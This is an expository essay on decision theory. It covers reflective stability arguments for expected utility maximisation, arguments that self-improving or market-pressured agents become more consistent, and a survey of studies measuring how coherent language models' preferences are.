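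This rules out Yudkowsky's circular tastes in pizza. Someone who chooses onion over pineapple, and pineapple over mushroom, rejects moves from onion to pineapple and from pineapple to mushroom. The average of these two moves is half a move from onion to mushroom. If they chose mushroom over onion, they would also reject the opposite move. So the proof derives transitivity rather than assuming it.

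It also rules out preferential gaps. If the collector takes whichever of the Fabergé egg and the wedding album is listed first, he rejects opposite moves in two scenarios. If he tosses a coin, he rejects both moves at once. To avoid this, he must always take the same one, and so behave as if he preferred it.

To prove the third lemma, we reverse every rejected move. The reversed moves form a second convex set, which shares no moves with the first. The hyperplane separation theorem then gives a flat boundary between the two sets. With three outcomes, the boundary is a line, and the agent's direction is the arrow at right angles to it that points away from the rejected moves. This is the same kind of arrow as the officer's in the triangle of prospects. In every scenario, the agent picks an available prospect that is as far as possible in that direction.

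An agent can have only one such arrow. If it had two, we could start from a prospect inside the triangle and move the same short distance along each to reach two new prospects. Each arrow would then require the agent to choose a different one of the two.

Some rejected moves may lie on the boundary, where the prospects tie. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* doesn't treat this as indifference, because the agent always does one thing or another. The fourth lemma applies the same reasoning within the boundary to find a second direction, and so on until no ties remain. Three outcomes need at most two directions, and four need at most three. The genie that avoided torture first and saved lives second had an ordered list of directions like this, so the theorem doesn't establish continuity. In this respect, its conclusion is like Fallenstein's result without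 the continuity axiom.

But it is stricter about ties. An ordinary expected utility maximiser who finds the cautious and bold plans equally good might toss a coin to choose between them. He wouldn't mind if his successor always chose the bold plan, but he still counts as unstable because the successor's prospects would differ from his.

The last lemma is the converse. A successor who acts like the leader gets as far as possible along the first direction in every scenario, so no other candidate gets further on average. If another candidate does equally well, the two are compared on the second direction, and then the third. The leader therefore has no reason to appoint anyone who would act differently.

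### What do the two assumptions bring in?

Version B of the director's story has the same structure as Hammond's decision tree, except that a successor replaces the agent's later self. Suppose a leader picks X over Y, and her successor will face that choice with probability p and otherwise get Z. Stability requires her to appoint someone who picks X, and so to choose pX + (1 − p)Z over pY + (1 − p)Z. This is the independence axiom, applied to choices instead of preferences. The theorem gives a new way to derive an ordering, but people who doubt independence will have the same doubts about stability.

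*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* motivates stability by comparing organisations. If every leader appoints someone who acts as they do, the organisation keeps behaving the same way, and otherwise its behaviour changes. That is true, but a leader can have a good reason to want a change. If the director uses Buchak's formula with r(p) = p², she prefers the second candidate's overall prospect, just as she would prefer the safer plan in Gustafsson's tree with the coin toss. She therefore appoints the second candidate in both versions. In version A, this candidate will take the 11 per cent chance of $1 million, although the director would take the 10 per cent chance of $5 million if she were choosing only between those two gambles. She ranks the overall prospects by the same formula throughout.

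If she keeps her job and is resolute, she takes the 11 per cent chance of $1 million herself after tails, though she wouldn't if someone offered her the same two options without the coin toss. Her choice depends on how she came to face the options as well as on what they are, so she rejects the first assumption. She can still appoint a successor who acts exactly as she would, as long as she tells him about the coin. Thornley's policy for preferential gaps breaks the same assumption, because the collector has to remember what he has turned down.

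The first assumption also prevents an action from being part of its own outcome, because every prospect has to be possible for every action. If climbing a mountain were an action and staying at the bottom an outcome, there would have to be a scenario in which climbing was certain to leave the climber at the bottom. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to someone who values climbing for its own sake, unless we redescribe reaching the top as an outcome of smaller actions.

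Few people choose their successors, but the post suggests that we do something similar when we think, because by settling on a plan before the next observation arrives, we choose what kind of agent will respond to it. The post also gives reasons to doubt this. We don't survey all the possible thoughts before having one, we may care about the thoughts themselves, and thinking improves our predictions, so the probabilities of the observations may depend on what we think.

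That independence matters for successors too. Suppose an expected utility maximiser has to send a representative across the desert where Parfit's driver reads people's intentions. The maximiser wouldn't pay the driver once he was safe, so he sends someone who would. He has chosen a successor who acts differently from him, but the theorem doesn't count this as instability, because whether the driver offers a lift depends on whom the maximiser sends.

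## Are real agents pushed towards consistency?

Even a sound argument that agents should satisfy the axioms doesn't show that they will. The coastguard officer who prefers the bold plan before the forecast and the cautious plan after it may be making a mistake, but he could keep making it for his whole career. For real agents to become consistent, something has to change the ones that violate the axioms.

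### Agents that redesign themselves

Omohundro expects self-improvement to push agents towards consistency. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argues that systems able to redesign themselves will converge on an architecture from von Neumann's work in economics. In a talk published by Self-Aware Systems (2009), he gives the example of a chess program that also aims to play checkers. Whenever it is about to act, it has to decide how much each game matters. If it gives both goals a weight in one utility function, it will settle every such conflict in the same way.

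In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro predicts that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to become more consistent. He calls the tendency a "drive", meaning that it will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

But a system could clarify its goals without ending up with a single utility function. The new coastguard officer with two views of the rescue could write both down, along with a rule to reject any plan that is worse on both. The charity director could keep using Buchak's formula but make herself resolute, and she would then stop paying for things she could have for free. Self-improvement gives a system a reason to remove whatever makes it do worse by its present goals, which may leave some violations of the axioms in place.

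### Pressure from outside

Grace makes an argument that also covers agents that can't redesign themselves. She imagines an assistant bot that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. The bot then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 weekly discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a membership that is no better than the original.

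If the bot really prefers better memberships and more money, and only weighs them inconsistently, it has a reason to stop wasting a dollar a week. Even if it can't change itself, its owner has a reason to repair it, and a bot that doesn't waste money has an advantage over it.

Consistency alone rules out no behaviour, but Grace thinks that pressure towards it makes some behaviour more likely. Suppose a creature is indifferent to trading a red ball for any number of blue balls between ten and fifteen. A dealer could repeatedly give it a red ball for fifteen blue balls and take the red ball back for ten, so that the creature loses five blue balls each time. If the creature becomes more consistent, it is more likely to settle on a rate of about twelve than to acquire an unrelated goal, such as riding a dolphin. It will then pursue much the same goals with less waste, so Grace expects agents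 to become more goal-directed as they become more consistent.

She doesn't estimate how strong the pressure is. People still make Allais's choices, so hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans consistent. As she notes, this tells us little about AI, because computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans just as long to learn. And if a system has no preferences, only a tendency to behave in certain ways, there may be nothing to make consistent.

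### Does the pizza lover have a reason to change?

Yudkowsky's pizza customer has circular preferences, so he pays a penny and ends up with the slice he started with after three trades. To an onlooker he has lost a penny for nothing, but he preferred the result of each trade to what he had before it. It isn't obvious why comparing where he started with where he ended should count for more than the three comparisons he made along the way.

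The problem is worse for someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. They are willing to buy an apple for $2 and sell it for $1, or to buy it for $1 and sell it for $2. By repeating these trades, they can get from any sum of money to any other without minding any step, so in effect they are indifferent between being rich and being poor. They can then justify becoming less consistent as easily as becoming more consistent. Inconsistent beliefs cause a similar problem in logic, where anything follows from a contradiction.

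Grace concedes in a note that a truly incoherent creature might have no reason, by its own standards, to become coherent. She guesses that such creatures often want to anyway.

The objection goes too far in the pizza case. If the customer compares whole plans, he prefers keeping his slice to going round in a circle. Any plan he likes better than keeping the slice, such as paying a penny for the first swap and stopping there, he also likes better than going round. So his circular tastes do give him a reason to avoid the round trip, but he can avoid it by looking ahead, without changing his tastes.

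Owners and competitors don't face this difficulty, because they judge the agent by their own interest in money. They therefore push the agent towards consistency more reliably than its own preferences do, but only where its inconsistency costs somebody money.

### Steering without a utility function

Some inconsistency does no harm. A reader of Fallenstein's post gave the example of a thermostat that brings a room to about 20 degrees whether it starts at 5 or at 15. The thermostat can do this without ranking prospects, because it never has to give up warmth to get something else.

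Now suppose someone puts an air conditioner in the same room and sets it to 18 degrees. The heater comes on below 19.5 degrees and the air conditioner above 18.5, so they spend much of the day working against each other. Each follows a sensible rule, but whoever pays for the electricity has a reason to put both under a single controller. As in Omohundro's chess and checkers problem, the conflict arises because two goals share a resource.

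An agent can also be a satisficer, which pursues a goal by stopping at the first option that is good enough. Suppose an officer takes the first plan he finds that saves at least 60 people on average. He treats all such plans as equally good and all others as equally bad, so he is indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and saving 60 for certain. But if each plan is replaced by a coin flip between it and a plan that is certain to save 50, the averages are 75 and 55, and only the first gamble is good enough. He violates independence, yet by his own standard he never does badly as long as he can find an acceptable plan.

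A different officer might want the highest possible chance of saving at least 60 people. He does maximise expected utility, with a utility of 1 if 60 or more people survive and 0 otherwise. He counts any outcome with at least 60 survivors as good enough but still looks for the plan most likely to achieve one, whereas the satisficer stops looking once he finds a plan that is good enough.

Wentworth separates having coherent utilities from the ability to reach a goal, which he calls consequentialism (not the decision-theoretic rule of the same name). His example of coherence without a goal is a conservative field in physics, such as gravity. A satellite that returns to its starting point has neither gained nor lost energy from gravity, whatever path it took, much as an expected utility maximiser can't lose by trading in a circle. Conversely, an agent with plenty of resources can reach its goal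 while wasting many of them. A coastguard with a hundred boats could send half of them back and forth all day and still rescue everyone.

Wentworth expects agents that pursue goals to end up with roughly coherent utilities in practice, though he knows of no good mathematical definition of consequentialism. If he is right, an agent's consistency should depend on how much it has to economise.

### Five hundred outcomes

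Researchers have begun to measure how consistent language models are. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options to average out any bias towards one position.

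They then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that the chance of choosing X over Y is

P(X over Y) = Φ((μ(X) − μ(Y)) / √(σ²(X) + σ²(Y)))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If X's average is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose X about 84 per cent of the time.

More capable models fitted this pattern better. In the largest ones, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected if coin flips decided every preference. This is good evidence of an overall ranking, although many of the triples must have been easy, since few agents would have trouble ranking outcomes like the asteroid.

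The evidence for completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured it by how decisively a model chose, but a model allowed to answer only "A" or "B" cannot report a preferential gap. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues read this as indifference, because counting such answers as 50–50 made the models' other choices easier to predict, but a preferential gap could produce the same answers. Thornley's test of adding a dollar to one option could distinguish a gap from indifference.

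Other work doesn't settle this either. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines completeness as the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on offer, so a model that always answered "A" would get a perfect score. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) is a better starting point. It uses 146 ladders of outcomes, where each rung is meant to be a small improvement on the one below. One could compare an outcome from one ladder with successive rungs of another and look for a range of rungs where the model has no preference.

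Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utility a model assigns to a gamble matches the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability. If $100 has a utility of 1 and getting nothing has a utility of 0, an even chance of each should have a utility of 0.5. The average gap between the two was smaller in more capable models, even when the probabilities weren't stated. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the weighted average of the utilities of individual Democratic candidates winning.

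This agreement is informative because the utilities came from how often a model chose one outcome over another, not from the gambles it would accept. But a small average error can hide the violations that matter most. Showing that a model has one direction would require offering it the same change in probabilities from different starting points, as Allais did, and checking that it never accepted the change from one starting point and refused it from another. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a test of all four VNM axioms that found widespread violations, though models did substantially better when they used more reasoning. It also points out that the continuity axiom places no constraint on choices among a finite collection of options, so no list of questions could show that a model lacked an absolute priority like the genie's aversion to infinite torture.

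### Wording, order and rival rankings

A common criticism of such tests is that the answers depend on how the questions are asked. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined assumptions behind surveys of language models' cultural values, including the assumption that the results describe the model rather than the survey's design. They concluded that these surveys have significant limitations and need systematic checks.

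Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed when they translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or inserted long software logs before the question. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. However, the correlation could be high over a wide range of outcomes even if the models often reversed their preferences between outcomes of similar value.

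Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found inconsistencies that wording and order can't explain. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair of 50 items, using four wordings of the question and showing each pair in both orders. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people to sacrifice to a runaway car, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. Even with the wording and order fixed, every model's answers were significantly inconsistent on every task.

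Their statistical test is stricter than a search for cycles. To pass, a model that chooses X over Y and Y over Z at least half the time must choose X over Z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. This condition holds if the same amount of random noise affects every item, but Mazeika and colleagues allow the noise to vary between items. Suppose X, Y and Z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with variances of 0.05, 0.05 and 10. The model will choose X over Y 99.9 per cent of the time, Y over Z 62 per cent and X over Z only 74 per cent, so it fails the test even though it has a single ranking. The cycle involving the athlete is stronger evidence, because unequal noise can't explain it.

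Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model has several rankings and picks one at random each time it answers. Three equally likely rankings, each listed from best to worst, are enough to produce a cycle: X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Each ranking is consistent, but across many answers X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each two thirds of the time. An agent like this steers in one direction in any single answer but may steer in another in the next.

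They estimated an effective number of rankings, which is 2 if two rankings are equally likely and about 1.4 if one of them accounts for 90 per cent of the answers. On the runaway-car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B scored 1.0 and GPT-OSS 20B scored 3.9, compared with 2.6 for human answers. But Gemma 4 31B scored 3.1 on the jokes, so a model can have one ranking on one subject and several on another. Different rankings also don't always reflect different values. OLMo 3 7B scored 4.9 on the sizes of cities, where there is a right answer, so some of the variation probably comes from different ways of guessing. The estimates are also less reliable at around five rankings.

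### Systematic and random errors

Averaging over repeated answers removes some of the variation that would matter in practice, since a user may act on a single answer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this variation directly. They usually collect at least 30 answers to each question and divide the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the target, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error.

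Error-incoherence describes what kind of mistakes an agent makes, not how large they are. Suppose one pilot aiming for a harbour always lands a mile north of it, while another lands half a mile north or half a mile south, equally often. The first pilot's squared error is 1, all from bias, so his error-incoherence is 0. The second pilot's squared error is only 0.25, but it all comes from variance, so his error-incoherence is 1.

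Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models had a smaller share on easy questions but the same or a larger share on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the share in most cases. Averaging several answers reduced it more reliably, but an agent often can't do this with actions because it can't undo them and try again.

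One of their experiments comes close to literal steering. They trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, they got closer to that point, but their systematic error (bias) fell much faster than their inconsistency (variance).

These results don't contradict the finding that larger models have more orderly preferences, because Mazeika and colleagues treat random variation as noise around a ranking, and Hägele and colleagues study that noise. But measuring error-incoherence requires a known target, so it can't be used to find out what an agent with unknown goals is steering towards. A low score isn't evidence of a goal either, since Shah's twitching agent would make the same mistake every time and score 0. To show that an agent was steering in a consistent wrong direction, one would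 have to show that its errors on *different* tasks all served the same end.

### From choosing to acting

An agent's ranking of outcomes is a direction of steering only if it affects what the agent does. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. But the models only had to state a choice and didn't have to act on it.

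Later work has given clearer evidence that models make orderly choices than that those choices affect their behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) used new questions and again found more coherent preferences in more capable models. But it also cites research in which the preferences models revealed through their behaviour were only moderately coherent.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested the link directly. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices they had held back. They then told each model that it was competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. Each task had two versions, one with an outcome the model ranked highly and one with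 an outcome it ranked low. Judges compared the two pieces of writing without knowing which was which.

The writing for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When Zhou and Ackerman added an instruction to make a strong effort, the new version won 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models hadn't already been doing their best. The models did respond to some consequences, since they wrote worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful. But Zhou and Ackerman chose those causes because developers had probably trained the models to oppose them, rather than using the models' own rankings.
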